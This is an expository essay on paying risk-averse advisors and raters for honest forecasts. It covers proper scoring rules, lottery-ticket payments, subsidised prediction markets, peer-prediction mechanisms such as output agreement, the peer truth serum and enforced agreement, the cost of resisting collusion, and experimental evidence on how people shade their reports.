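The extra incentive is expensive. If the advisor does the research, the company pays an average of about 81 under Liu and Saona's rule and about 31 under the other. Their model limits what the company can owe in any single case but doesn't minimize the average payment.

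The company also learns less from each report. It finds out whether her belief is above or below the prior, but she has no reason to distinguish 0.3 from 0.9. Telling the truth is only one of her best choices, and Liu and Saona leave strictly proper rules as an open problem. With more than two outcomes, the best rule is a menu of bets, and the company must still work out how generous the menu should be.

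### One set of payments for every attitude

A company that doesn't know its advisor's risk aversion might look for a payment rule that keeps all advisors honest. Liu and Saona show that the company can learn little about a yes-or-no event from such a rule. Unless the advisor reports a probability of 0 or 1, the rule must either ignore her report or pay one fixed amount if the outcome she calls more likely occurs and a lower one if it doesn't. The company can learn that she thinks solar is more likely to succeed than fail, but not whether she puts the chance at 0.55 or 0.95. If she reports 0 or 1, the rule may also impose an extra penalty if the outcome she called impossible happens.

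The proof starts with the limit as θ grows, where an advisor cares only about the worse of the two payments she might receive. Every report other than 0 and 1 must therefore have the same worst payment, or she would always choose the report with the highest one. Two reports that both pay this minimum after a success must also pay the same after a failure, because otherwise everyone would prefer the more generous report. The same reasoning applies to reports that pay the minimum after a failure, so there are at most two different pairs of payments. An extremely cautious advisor chooses the pair that puts the minimum on the less likely outcome, so the switch between pairs must come at one half. An advisor who believes the odds are even must be indifferent between the pairs, so the high payments in the two pairs must be equal.

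Extreme caution makes the proof simple, but a smooth rule already fails for two advisors with different degrees of risk aversion. Let s₁ and s₀ be the payments after success and failure, and let s₁′ and s₀′ be their rates of change as the report rises. If reporting the true belief q is best, a tiny change in the report can't help, so

q s₁′e^(−θs₁) + (1 − q)s₀′e^(−θs₀) = 0.

If this holds for two values of θ and the payments change with the report, then s₁ must equal s₀. But if the two payments are equal over a range of reports, they change at the same rate, and the equation can hold only if that rate is zero, so the payments don't depend on the report.

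### Paying in chances of a prize

The principal can get a full probability from an advisor of unknown risk aversion if she adds a draw of her own. She fixes a prize, say 100, and uses a proper score that always lies between 0 and 1 as the advisor's chance of winning it. Once the outcome is known, a computer picks a random number between 0 and 1, and the advisor wins if it is below her score. If u is her utility of money, her expected utility is

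u(0) + [u(100) − u(0)] × E[S].

As long as she prefers 100 to nothing, the term in brackets is positive, and she does best by maximising her expected score E[S]. With a proper score, that means telling the truth. The argument doesn't depend on the curvature of u, so it covers both risk-averse and risk-seeking advisors. Her existing wealth doesn't matter either, as long as it doesn't depend on the outcome.

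The idea dates back at least to Allen's *Discovering personal probabilities when utility functions are unknown* (1987). Nicolas Lambert (2011) extended it to people who don't maximise expected utility but still prefer better odds of a prize. The conversion also works for payments that depend on other people's answers.

The lottery makes each of the energy company's advisors behave as if she were risk-neutral, so a rule that is manipulation-proof for risk-neutral advisors can work for all of them, provided the payments have upper and lower limits. The cautious shareholder described earlier recommended a certain $9 million over a risky option that averaged $10 million. Suppose profits always lie between zero and $20 million, and her chance of winning the prize is the profit divided by $20 million. The risky option then gives her a 50% chance and the certain one 45%, so she recommends the risky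 one.

The lottery can't fix a rule that gives risk-neutral advisors a reason to steer the company's decision. Suppose the company scores only the advice about the plant it builds. Under the quadratic score, an advisor has a 75% chance of winning the lottery if she advises honestly and an 81.25% chance if she steers the company to wind.

It also helps little when the company divides scores by an option's chance of selection. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so if wind has a 1% chance of being built, the company must divide all the scores by 100. An honest advisor who puts solar's chance at 0.5 and wind's at 0.25 would then win the prize 1.56% of the time. A prize of 10,000 would bring her average pay back to 156.25, but an advisor with θ = 0.01 would value the contract at only 1.6.

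### What the lottery takes from an honest advisor

An advisor who reports 0.75 under the quadratic rule receives 93.75 after a success or 43.75 after a failure. A lottery instead gives her a 93.75% chance of winning 100 after a success or a 43.75% chance after a failure. Overall she wins with probability 0.75 × 0.9375 + 0.25 × 0.4375 = 0.8125, so her average pay is still 81.25. But the variance rises from about 469 to 10,000 × 0.8125 × 0.1875, or about 1,523. She also loses her guaranteed minimum of 43.75 and gets nothing almost one time in five.

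The table gives the certainty equivalent of each contract for an advisor who believes the probability is 0.75. The last column shows what the company would pay on average if it knew θ and used the adjusted payments instead.

| θ per unit of pay | Quadratic rule, honest report | Quadratic rule, best shaded report | Lottery, honest report | Average cost of adjusted payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.25 | 81.25 | 81.25 | 81.25 |
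| 0.01 | 78.72 | 79.47 | 72.07 | 75.44 |
| 0.02 | 75.88 | 78.44 | 60.62 | 68.34 |
| 0.05 | 67.07 | 77.02 | 32.90 | 43.00 |

Liu and Saona point out that their adjusted payment is the certainty equivalent of such a lottery ticket, meaning that the advisor values the two equally. A company that knows θ can, in effect, buy the ticket from her at the lowest price she would accept. At θ = 0.02, this saves the company about 13 on average.

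Suppose an advisor with θ = 0.02 could earn a certain 70 elsewhere and would never shade a forecast, whatever the contract rewarded. She accepts the quadratic rule, which is worth 75.88 to her, and refuses the lottery, which is worth 60.62. Switching to the lottery costs her about 15 and prevents shading she would never have done. To get her back, the company would have to add a fixed fee of at least 9.38. An advisor who would have shaded her report loses even more from the switch, about 18, so the lottery makes the job less attractive to anyone who dislikes risk, honest or not.

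A smaller prize and a larger fixed fee would solve this problem for an advisor who already has her information. With a fee of 60.94 and a prize of 25, her average pay is still 81.25, but the contract is worth 80.20 to her at θ = 0.02. That is more than honest reporting is worth to her under the quadratic rule, and she still has no reason to shade her report.

The choice is harder when the advisor can do research. Suppose she starts at even odds and can pay to learn whether the chance is 3/4 or 1/4. At θ = 0.02, she would spend up to 3.44 under the quadratic rule and up to 8.34 under the full lottery. Under the quadratic rule, an advisor who knows nothing can report 0.5 and receive a certain 75. The lottery has no safe report, so she can reduce her risk only by getting better information. With the smaller prize, she would spend at most 1.78. A large prize therefore gives advisors who accept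 the job more reason to do research, but it also leads more advisors to turn the job down.

The draw also has to happen before the advisor can sell her ticket. After a success, her ticket has a 93.75% chance of winning, and a risk-neutral buyer would pay up to 93.75 for it. After a failure, a buyer would pay up to 43.75. If she expects to sell at those prices, she faces the same payments as under the ordinary quadratic rule and will shade her report.

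### When advisors forecast in turn

*Subsidized Prediction Markets for Risk Averse Traders* (Dimitrov, Sami and Epelman, 2009) presents a prediction market with random payments, designed to keep every trader honest without anyone knowing how risk-averse she is. Honest trading in this market is "myopically optimal", meaning it is best for a trader who considers only her current trade. But a trader's expected reward, relative to what her information is worth, falls exponentially as the number of traders grows.

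They also proved that any mechanism must sometimes leave a trader with an exponentially small reward if it makes honesty myopically optimal at every level of risk aversion and has the other natural properties they expect of a market. *Subsidized Prediction Mechanisms for Risk-Averse Agents* (2015), the journal version, states the same result for sequential forecasting in general.

A simplified market shows how the requirements conflict. Suppose its traders refuse any chance of a loss, so the market can never make them pay, and suppose it pays nothing to a trader who leaves the forecast unchanged. If a trader agrees with the current forecast but a different report could win her money in some outcome she thinks possible, she will make that report because she has nothing to lose. To keep her honest, the market must therefore pay nothing for any report. It can avoid this only by giving every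 trader some chance of winning simply for taking part.

But then people will sign up under several names. One remedy is to have a single prize and let each newcomer take half of the previous trader's stake in it, so that a person who enters twice only splits her own stake. Let a trader with stake a win the prize with probability

a × [1 + S(new forecast) − S(old forecast)]/2.

A trader in this market can't lose money, does best by reporting honestly, and gains nothing by trading under a second name. If the prize is $100, a trader with a full stake who correctly moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.75 adds about $3.13 to her average pay. The tenth trader holds 1/512 of the prize, so the same correction adds only 0.6 cents. By the twentieth trader, it adds about a thousandth of a cent. The rewards shrink exponentially because this market treats every newcomer alike. Dimitrov and colleagues' more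 general theorem shows that no mechanism meeting all their conditions can avoid this shrinkage.

Karimi and Dimitrov, in *On the Road to Making Science of “Art”*, object that the result depends on traders whose risk aversion has no limit. Such a trader might prefer a certain $0.01 to a 99% chance of $1,000,000, and they note that nobody has observed people like that. Dimitrov co-wrote both papers, so he is partly revising his own earlier position. The objection seems right for practical purposes. If traders' risk aversion has a limit, the organiser can ask them to accept small losses and can tolerate small errors in their reports.

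However, Karimi and Dimitrov prove that no market with non-random payments can get exact beliefs from traders whose risk preferences are unknown, even if those preferences are bounded. Paying traders by lottery could work in principle, but Karimi and Dimitrov cite evidence that people dislike being paid by chance, and they know of no prediction market that works this way. They therefore try to keep the error in traders' reports small.

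Their main tool is liquidity, which determines how much a trader has to stake to move the price. In a market based on the logarithmic score, a trader who moves the forecast from r₀ to r receives b ln(r/r₀) if the event happens and b ln[(1 − r)/(1 − r₀)] if it doesn't. A larger b means more liquidity. With exponential utility and a belief p, her best report satisfies

log-odds(r) = [log-odds(p) + θb × log-odds(r₀)]/(1 + θb),

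where the log-odds of a probability p is ln[p/(1 − p)]. A cautious trader stops somewhere between the current price and her belief, and she reports her exact belief only if the market already agrees with her.

Suppose θ is 0.0001 per dollar, the price is 0.5 and she believes the event has a probability of 0.75. The last column shows the price after someone buys 100 shares, each paying $1 if the event happens.

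| Liquidity b | Her report | Price after a purchase of 100 shares |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.748 | 0.731 |
| $1,000 | 0.731 | 0.525 |
| $10,000 | 0.634 | 0.502 |

Low liquidity makes her report more accurate but lets small trades move the price a lot. Karimi and Dimitrov calculate how much liquidity an organiser can provide while keeping the largest error within a chosen limit, given a bound on how risk-averse or risk-seeking traders might be. Some prediction market researchers had described choosing the amount of liquidity as an art.

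The error matters most when there are few traders. In the most liquid market in the table, each trader closes half the gap in log-odds between the price and her belief. If five people who each put the probability at 0.75 trade in turn, the price reaches 0.74. A company's internal market may not attract five people who know anything about a given project. Such markets also most need a subsidy from the organiser. Karimi (2017), in *Essays in Corporate Prediction Markets*, compared matching markets on two public exchanges and found that the subsidised ones absorbed information faster when there were fewer than 310 trades.

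### Insurance borrowed from auctions

Auction designers faced a similar problem. Some auctions choose the winner partly at random, and bidding honestly is best only for people who don't mind the risk. *Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss* (Dughmi and Peres, 2018) shows how to convert any such auction into one that is also honest for risk-averse bidders, without changing who wins or what anyone pays on average. The auctioneer doesn't have to know how risk-averse the bidders are.

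Suppose a bidder values an item at 100, has an even chance of winning it and would pay 40 if she won. She gains 60 or nothing, which is 30 on average. The converted auction charges her 70 if she wins and gives her 30 if she loses, so she is 30 better off either way. A false bid would gain her no more than 30 on average, because honest bidding was optimal for risk-neutral bidders in the original auction and the conversion doesn't change the average gain from any bid. A false bid might also expose her to risk. A risk-averse bidder therefore has no reason to lie.

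This contract would be ideal for an advisor because honesty would carry no risk, but it doesn't work for forecasts. If the company insured the quadratic rule in the same way, it would use the advisor's own report to calculate her average pay and give her that amount for certain. Every advisor would then claim to be certain, because a report of 1 would earn 100, while an honest report of 0.75 would earn 81.25. Without insurance, an advisor who believed the probability was 0.75 would expect only 75 from reporting 1.

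The auctioneer knows how likely each result is after any set of bids, because the auction itself makes the draw. The insurance is therefore fair even to a bidder who lies. But the company is paying to learn how likely the advisor thinks solar is to succeed, which only she knows. If it calculates the insurance from a false report, the terms are wrong, and she can profit from the mistake.

The principal can still insure the advisor against chances it controls, such as the random draw between solar and wind. One example is the rule described earlier that pays an honest advisor the same average amount whichever plant is drawn. She still bears the risk that the chosen plant does unexpectedly well or badly, and the company can't insure her against that without losing the incentive for an honest forecast.

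Dughmi and Peres mention two drawbacks that affect advisors as well as bidders. The principal takes on the risk she removes from the other side, and payments may have to flow in both directions. An advisor with limited liability couldn't sign a contract that sometimes required her to pay the company.

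## Paying for honesty when no answer can be checked

All the payment rules described so far depend on something the principal eventually observes, usually how the chosen option performs. Much advice can't be checked this way. Nobody finds out for certain whether a research proposal deserved its grade or a restaurant deserved its stars. In other cases, the advisor controls the outcome. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, describe an admissions committee member with an effective veto. She can always make her rating match the outcome by rating the candidate badly, much as the traffic forecaster could empty Route A by predicting a jam.

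When no answer can be checked, peer prediction pays each person based on how her report relates to someone else's. The advisors in this literature are mostly raters, such as customers, reviewers or people who label data. An honest rater's pay depends on luck in two ways, because her own experience may be untypical and so may her peer's.

### Betting on a peer's report

Simply paying raters to agree with each other doesn't ensure honest reports. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a product is equally likely to be high or low quality. A high-quality product gives 85% of its users a good experience, and a low-quality one 45%. A rater who had a bad experience still thinks the next rater will have a good one with probability 0.54. If she is paid only for agreeing with the next rater, she will report a good experience.

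Miller and colleagues treat a rater's report as a forecast of a peer's report. The rater says only "good" or "bad", and the principal calculates the probability that an honest rater with that experience would assign to the peer saying "good". This is 0.71 if she reports "good" and 0.54 if she reports "bad". The principal then uses a proper scoring rule to score that probability against the peer's actual report. Under the logarithmic rule, a rater who had a bad experience expects a score of −0.69 if she reports it and −0.75 if she says "good". Honesty is her best choice as long as her peer is honest and the principal knows the probabilities.

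Rating also takes effort. In this example, a rater who tries the product and reports honestly scores only 0.024 more, on average, than one who says "good" without trying it. If trying it costs her $1, the principal has to multiply the scores by at least 41.5. Logarithmic scores are negative, so the principal must also add a constant to persuade her to take part. Adding $27.21 makes her average pay exactly $1:

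| Her report | Peer says "good" | Peer says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | gains $13.10 | loses $24.33 |
| "Bad" | gains $1.33 | loses $4.60 |

An honest rater does work worth $1, but her pay has a standard deviation of about $14. She loses $24.33 almost one time in five. If raters have limited liability, the principal must add $51.54 instead, and the average payment rises to $25.33.

Under this contract, risk aversion can lead raters to say "bad" about products they liked. Saying "good" commits a rater to a confident forecast that can win or lose a lot, while saying "bad" earns roughly the same either way. A rater with exponential utility who had a good experience prefers to say "bad" if her θ is above about 0.018 per dollar, which means she would give up about 90 cents to avoid a $10 coin toss.

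Miller and colleagues saw that risk aversion breaks the incentive and offered three remedies. Two appeared in the previous section. The principal can adjust the payments if it knows the rater's utility function, or pay in chances of a prize if it doesn't. The third is to score the rater against several peers and pay the average. In the example, a very large number of peers would reduce the standard deviation from $13.90 to $6.04. It can't go lower, because the peers all used the same product and she doesn't know its quality.

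### Agreement, rare answers and penalties

Later mechanisms ask each rater many similar questions and pay for patterns of agreement, so the principal needs to know less about the probabilities. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) examines how the pay varies under several of these mechanisms.

Output agreement pays a rater for the share of questions on which she and a peer give the same answer. The only luck in her pay is whether the peer saw what she saw, and this averages out over many questions. If they agree with probability m on each of n questions, the standard deviation of the share is √(m(1 − m)/n). But raters are honest only if, whatever answer a rater sees, her peer most likely saw the same one, which is not the case in the product example.

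The peer truth serum, a different mechanism from Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, relaxes this condition by paying more for matches on rare answers. If a fraction R of raters see an answer, a match on it pays 1/R. Honesty then pays best on average if seeing an answer makes it more likely that the peer saw it too. The large payments for rare answers also make pay more variable.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, 5% of raters see the rare one, and two raters both see it with probability 0.03. A match on the rare answer pays 20, and a match on the common one pays 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

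| Strategy | Chance of 20 | Chance of 1.05 | Chance of nothing | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 3% | 93% | 4% | 1.58 |
| Always the rare answer | 5% | 0% | 95% | 1.00 |

The lie lowers the rater's average payment but makes the top payment more likely. It appeals to a rater who gets nothing unless her score exceeds 1.05, for instance because the principal pays a bonus above some threshold. It also appeals to a rater who loves risk enough to value a payment of 20 at more than 46.5 times a payment of 1.05, though 20 is only about 19 times as much money. No risk-averse rater has such preferences, so none would choose this lie.

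A cautious rater may instead hide a rare answer when her peer would probably miss it. If the chance that both see it falls to 0.01, a rater who has seen it can report it for a 20% chance of earning 20, or give the common answer for an 80% chance of earning 1.05. Honesty pays 4 on average and lying pays 0.84, but she prefers to lie if her risk aversion θ is above about 0.27 per unit of pay. That is strong risk aversion for payments of this size, but she would be hiding answers that few other raters could supply.

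Correlated agreement uses another method to discourage raters from just giving the popular answer. In its simplest form, a rater gains a point if her answer matches her peer's on the same question and loses a point if it matches the peer's answer to a different question. Someone who always gives the popular answer gains and loses points equally often.

The penalties expose a rater to a risk that she can avoid by lying. Suppose there are two questions, two equally common answers, and an 80% chance of agreement on each question. If the principal uses each question once for the bonus and once for the penalty, and averages the results, an honest rater scores 1 with probability 0.32, 0 with probability 0.66 and −1 with probability 0.02, for an average of 0.3. If she gives the same answer to both questions, she is certain to score 0. She prefers this if her risk aversion θ exceeds ln 16, or about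 2.8 per point.

### Honesty for anyone who wants a higher score

Zhang and colleagues propose a standard that rules out all these temptations. Let S(honest) be a rater's score when she and her peer are both honest, and S(other) her score when she alone uses some other strategy. A mechanism is stochastic-dominance truthful if

Pr[S(honest) ≥ t] ≥ Pr[S(other) ≥ t]

for every threshold t and every other strategy. Honesty then gives her the best chance of reaching any score she might care about. By a standard result in economics, this is the same as saying that honesty maximises expected utility for every utility function that rises with the score. It therefore covers risk-averse raters, gamblers and people working towards a bonus, though it still assumes an honest peer.

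The truth serum fails the standard at its highest payment, and correlated agreement fails it at its lowest. Mechanisms that estimate the statistical dependence between two raters' answers also fail. If a rater happens to see "yes" on every question, her honest answers are all the same, so they show no dependence on anything and score zero. A few false "no" answers might score more. Output agreement meets the standard whenever it is truthful on average, because each question has only two possible scores.

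Any truthful mechanism with bounded scores can meet the standard by applying the lottery of Miller and colleagues to the final score, a method Zhang and colleagues call direct rounding. The result is noisy, because a rater who answers 100 questions well may still lose the single draw. Partition rounding reduces the noise by dividing the questions into K groups, holding a lottery for each and averaging the results. The groups can't share questions, because the guarantee depends on the draws being independent.

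Zhang and colleagues measure the noise by sensitivity. Let e be the probability that a rater actually works on a question instead of guessing at random in proportion to how common the answers are. Then

sensitivity = (rate at which the average score rises with e) / (standard deviation of the score).

With n questions, direct rounding divides the sensitivity of output agreement by √n, so with 100 questions a tenth of it remains. Partition rounding is √K times as sensitive as direct rounding.

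They also designed enforced agreement, a mechanism for two-answer questions that needs no lottery. The principal decides in advance how many times each answer should appear. If a rater gives one answer too often, the principal changes randomly chosen copies of it to the other answer, and then pays for agreement. Suppose the target is five of each over ten questions, and the rater honestly answers "no" seven times and "yes" three times. The principal changes two of the "no" answers to "yes". If the rater had misreported one "no" as "yes" and one "yes" as "no", the final totals would still be five of each, but two more answers would contradict what she saw. Each of those answers is less likely to match her peer's, so her chance of reaching any given score falls.

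The table applies these definitions to the rare-answer example with 100 questions and full effort, where the raters agree 96% of the time. The last column, $10 divided by the sensitivity, shows the risk to an honest rater if working on every question must earn her $10 more on average than guessing.

| Mechanism | Sensitivity | Standard deviation of honest pay |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 2.81 | $3.56 |
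| Enforced agreement, target of 95 common and 5 rare | 2.32 | $4.31 |
| Enforced agreement, target of 50 each | 1.33 | $7.53 |
| Truth serum, one lottery per question | 1.07 | $9.32 |
| Correlated agreement, one lottery per pair of questions | 0.39 | $25.70 |
| Truth serum, a single lottery | 0.11 | $93 |

Output agreement looks best when honest work is compared with random guessing, but a lazy rater would instead give the common answer every time. She would match her peer on 95% of the questions, compared with 96% for honest work. For honest work to earn $10 more than this strategy, the standard deviation of an honest rater's pay would have to be almost $20. Under the other mechanisms, always giving the common answer earns no more than guessing, so enforced agreement is the better choice here.

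Zhang and colleagues found a similar ranking. They used the pattern of agreement in a data set about whether chemical compounds were suitable for synthesis. Enforced agreement was the most sensitive of the mechanisms that kept the guarantee without output agreement's stronger condition. The truth serum with a lottery per question did better only when the two answers were within about three percentage points of an even split. A simple target of equal numbers also usually beat the truth serum, even though the truth serum requires the principal to know how common the answers are.

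They also simulated 50 raters who each answered 50 of 500 questions and received a bonus for scoring above the 75th percentile. Enforced agreement needed the smallest budget for a given amount of effort, and the bonus was cheaper than the best linear payment, especially when the principal wanted a lot of effort. A principal can use such a bonus only if the mechanism keeps raters honest when their pay is not linear in their score.

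The guarantee for enforced agreement doesn't extend to most questions with more than two answers. With three answers, it holds only if a rater's chance of seeing each answer is the same whichever wrong answer her peer saw. In tests on tweets that people had sorted into four sentiment categories, the truth serum with a lottery per question was the most sensitive mechanism that kept the guarantee.

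### Rankings and forecasts

Paying for agreement works better when raters rank things, because there is often no popular answer to copy. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) pay a rater for each pair of items that she and a randomly chosen peer put in the same order. They assume that nothing distinguishes the items beforehand and that each rater is more likely to see any two in their true order than in reverse. Under these assumptions, a rater's honest view of a pair is more likely to match her peer's than to contradict it, whatever else she knows.

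Honest ranking is provably stochastically dominant under these conditions, because any false ranking can be turned into the honest one through a series of swaps that each improve the rater's prospects. Suppose two raters rank three proposals, and each pair placed in the wrong order halves the chance that a rater perceives that ranking.

| Pairs in the same order as the peer's | Honest ranking | Two neighbouring items swapped |
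|---|---|---|
| At least one | 89% | 86% |
| At least two | 62% | 56% |
| All three | 24% | 19% |

The mechanism also accepts lists of the best few items or rankings of part of the set, and some raters can be more accurate than others. In experiments with simulated rankings and real sushi preferences, Chen and colleagues found that it had the highest normalised sensitivity of the mechanisms they tested. One remaining weakness is that the items are no longer alike beforehand if the raters know that one proposal comes from a famous laboratory. Another is that raters could agree perfectly by all ranking the proposals alphabetically.

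*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that scores probability forecasts against the final forecast instead of the true outcome. People forecast in turn, and after each report the market closes with a fixed probability. Each person is paid for how much she improved the forecast, judged against the final one, except for the last few, who receive a flat fee. The final forecaster has seen all the earlier reports, so it is hard to mislead her when enough other information arrives in between.

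Srinivasan and colleagues assume risk-neutral forecasters, but their design exposes an honest forecaster to less risk than an ordinary market would. If she moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.75, a logarithmic market that settles on the outcome pays her 0.41 if the event happens and charges her 0.69 if it doesn't. If her pay depends on the final forecast instead, she gains 0.30 when that forecast is 0.9 and loses 0.03 when it is 0.6. Her average pay is the same as long as later forecasters are honest, but it varies less because it depends on a probability rather than on whether the event happens.

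### The cheapest payments leave no room for caution

A principal who only needs to deter lying can pay much less than under a scoring rule. In *Minimum Payments that Reward Honest Reputation Feedback*, Jurca and Faltings (2006) compute the lowest average payments that make honesty worthwhile, cover the cost of reporting and never require a rater to pay.

In one example, a customer reviews a plumber. She could gain 2% of the price of the job by praising bad work and 6% by criticising good work, perhaps because the plumber would then charge less. Per review, the logarithmic rule would cost 22% of the price, the quadratic rule 19%, and the spherical rule, another well-known proper rule, 17%. The cheapest payments that would keep her honest cost 7% on average. They pay her 8.6% if she and another customer both report good work, 10% if both report bad work, and nothing if they disagree. In 2,000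 randomly generated settings, scoring rules again cost two to three times as much as the cheapest payments.

These payments are just enough to offset the temptation for a risk-neutral customer. After a bad job, she earns the same on average from honesty as from false praise plus the 2%, but the 2% is certain and the honest payments vary more. Any risk-averse customer with exponential utility would therefore prefer to lie, and the principal would have to add a margin to the payments to keep her honest.

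The payments also rely on the customer sharing the principal's beliefs. In an example from Jurca and Faltings's *Robust Incentive-Compatible Feedback Payments*, a customer can gain 5% by lying in either direction, and the principal thinks the plumber is good with probability 0.80. The cheapest payments are then 8.3% for agreeing on good work and 15% for agreeing on bad work. But a customer who starts with a probability of 0.82 expects 8.7% from praising a bad job and only 8.2% from reporting it. Asking for her belief along with her review doesn't help, because if she claims to have started at 0.11, the principal calculates new payments under which praising a bad job is worth 17.6%.

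Jurca and Faltings therefore look for payments that keep customers honest across a range of starting beliefs. In the plumber example, covering every starting belief between 0.7 and 0.9 requires payments of about 11% of the price for agreeing on good work and 26% for agreeing on bad work. This raises the average cost by 45%, from 7.4% to 10.8% of the price. The standard deviation of an honest customer's pay rises by about 70%, so her risk grows faster than the principal's cost.

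### What resistance to collusion costs honest raters

Raters who coordinate can earn more than honest ones and avoid the risk. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) uses a similar plumber example, with payments that make honesty worth at least $1 more than lying. A customer earns $1.54 if she and one other customer both report good work, and $2.62 if both report bad work. Honest customers average $1.40 and get nothing a fifth of the time. If all customers agree to report bad work whatever happens, each is guaranteed $2.62.

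Comparing each report with several others lowers the average cost. Jurca and Faltings prove that the cheapest way to use a group of reports is to pay only when all of them agree. Paying this way also makes collusion more attractive. To prevent everyone from giving the same report, they pay a rater when all but one of the others agree with her and give almost nothing for unanimity. This rule requires at least four reports. The table compares the three rules for honest customers, using the payments their formulas give for groups of four.

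| When a customer earns money | Average pay | Standard deviation | Honest customers who get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer agrees | $1.40 | $0.79 | 20% |
| All three peers agree | $1.15 | $1.02 | 37% |
| Exactly two of three peers agree | $1.82 | $3.53 | 77% |

Resistance to collusion adds 58% to the cost of the unanimous rule, but it more than triples the standard deviation of an honest customer's pay, because her pay now depends on exactly one of her peers having a different experience. The principal can pay much less if it accepts that raters might coordinate on a false report, provided that doing so would earn them less than honesty.

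Collusion is cheaper to resist when only some raters take part. In 5,000 random problems, Jurca and Faltings found that resisting it cost almost nothing extra when fewer than a third of the raters colluded, but the cost rose exponentially beyond that point. They also proved that if more than half collude, no payments can make honesty each colluder's best choice regardless of what the others do. If one person controls several accounts and wants to maximise the accounts' total pay, a single honest report from someone else is enough in principle to keep her honest. But the payments become very large, and the cost grows exponentially once she controls more than half the accounts.

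No payments can give raters a strict incentive to be honest if they can share information after seeing the product. Once a rater knows what the others will report, her payment for each possible answer is fixed, so the answer that pays the most doesn't depend on what she saw.

*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) proposes a method for questions with two answers. It leaves the false equilibria in place but makes honesty pay more on average than any of them, by choosing a suitable scoring rule and slightly changing the mechanism. Raters who look for the best-paying way to coordinate would then report honestly. A very cautious group might still prefer a false equilibrium with a lower but certain payment.

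### Paying raters by rank

A principal who can't fine raters can still motivate them with prizes for the highest scores. Zhang and colleagues cite a result by Zhang and Schoenebeck that when scores in such tournaments follow a normal distribution, the sensitivity of the scoring mechanism determines how large a budget the principal needs for a given amount of effort.

The reason is clearest with two raters who work equally hard and whose scores are independent. If one of them works slightly more, her chance of winning rises at a rate of about 0.28 times the sensitivity. Suppose effort e costs e², so her marginal cost at e = 1 is 2. To motivate that effort, the prize must be about 7.1 divided by the sensitivity. With the sensitivities in the earlier table, the prize is about 3 under enforced agreement, 6.6 under the truth serum with a lottery per question, and 18 under correlated agreement.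 In each case, an honest rater who works as hard as her rival still has an even chance of getting nothing.

Tournaments can also undo the stochastic-dominance guarantee. That guarantee concerns a rater's own score, while her rank depends on how her score varies with her rivals' scores. Zhang and colleagues point out that a rater who lies might slightly worsen her own distribution of scores and still win more often, if lying makes her score high when her rivals' scores are low. Designing peer prediction that keeps raters honest in tournaments remains an open problem.

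### How real raters respond

Raters readily take part in at least one simple version of these schemes. In the ESP Game, which Jurca and Faltings describe, two randomly paired players see the same picture and earn points when they type the same word for it. Players produced a very large number of image labels with points as their only reward. But the game is a weak test of honesty, because the players had little at stake and no obvious reason to lie.

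In an experiment by Gao and colleagues on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, raters who received a flat fee reported truthfully more often than those who received peer-prediction payments, according to Kong and colleagues. The raters only had to pass on a signal they had been given, so the payments could not reward effort. The experimenters also told them what each combination of reports would pay, but not that honesty was a good strategy if others were honest too. A real principal could explain this, and Kong and colleagues think it would have good reason to.

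Training may help, as Miller and colleagues cite a 1989 experiment in which people learned through practice and feedback that honesty was their best response to a proper scoring rule. They also cite a 1973 comparison in which people struggled with scoring rules that mixed gains and losses. Adding a constant to every payment avoids that confusion, but in the product example it raised the price of a $1 review to $25. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the experimental evidence on peer prediction as limited and mixed, with results depending on whether raters can coordinate on uninformative answers and how much effort the task takes.

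## How far risk aversion distorts advice in experiments

The effect of the risk depends on how cautious advisors are about the sums they can actually win or lose. An advisor with the risk-aversion coefficient of 0.0001 per dollar used in several earlier examples would barely change her report under a quadratic score that pays at most $100. If she believed an event had a 90% chance, she would report 89.9%. Experimenters have tested this with dice and urns, where they know the true probability and can measure how far each report falls from it. Many participants shade their reports much more than the advisor in this example would, but risk aversion may be only part of the reason.

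### Reports under small and large payments

*Eliciting Beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2010) describes an experiment with 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, where the exchange rate let the experimenters offer unusually large rewards. For each of 30 events, such as two ten-sided dice giving a number from 1 to 25, participants picked one of 149 pairs of payments, one amount if the event happened and another if it didn't. The pairs came from a quadratic rule, so choosing one amounted to reporting a probability. The experimenters then drew one event at random, rolled the dice and paid everyone for that event.

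One group could earn up to 4,000 CFA francs, or about $9. A second could earn up to ten times as much, slightly more than a graduate's average starting monthly salary. A third saw the second group's payments but knew they were hypothetical, and received a flat 3,000 francs. Four more groups had the first group's payments, plus either a bonus if the event happened or the chance to bet on it.

Armantier and Treich fitted a curve to each group's reports and estimated its slope at the point where reports match the true probability. Honest reporting gives a slope of 1, and giving the same report for every event gives a slope of 0. The last two columns show the reports each curve implies for the simplest events.

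| Group | People | Slope | Report for a 25% chance | Report for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $9 | 43 | 0.74 | 31% | 84% |
| Up to $88 | 43 | 0.29 | 43% | 67% |
| Up to $88, hypothetical | 48 | 0.90 | 27% | 88% |
| Up to $9, plus $4 if the event happens | 41 | 0.62 | 32% | 79% |
| Up to $9, plus $18 if the event happens | 44 | 0.52 | 32% | 74% |
| Up to $9, plus a bet that can double | 41 | 0.54 | 36% | 78% |
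| Up to $9, plus a bet that can quadruple | 41 | 0.50 | 33% | 73% |

Participants who stood to earn the larger payments in real money reported a 90% chance as 67%. The hypothetical group saw the same table of payments and shaded its reports very little, but it answered less carefully. On the ten simplest events, its members ranked neighbouring events in the wrong order 1.7 times on average, compared with 1.1 times in the $9 group.

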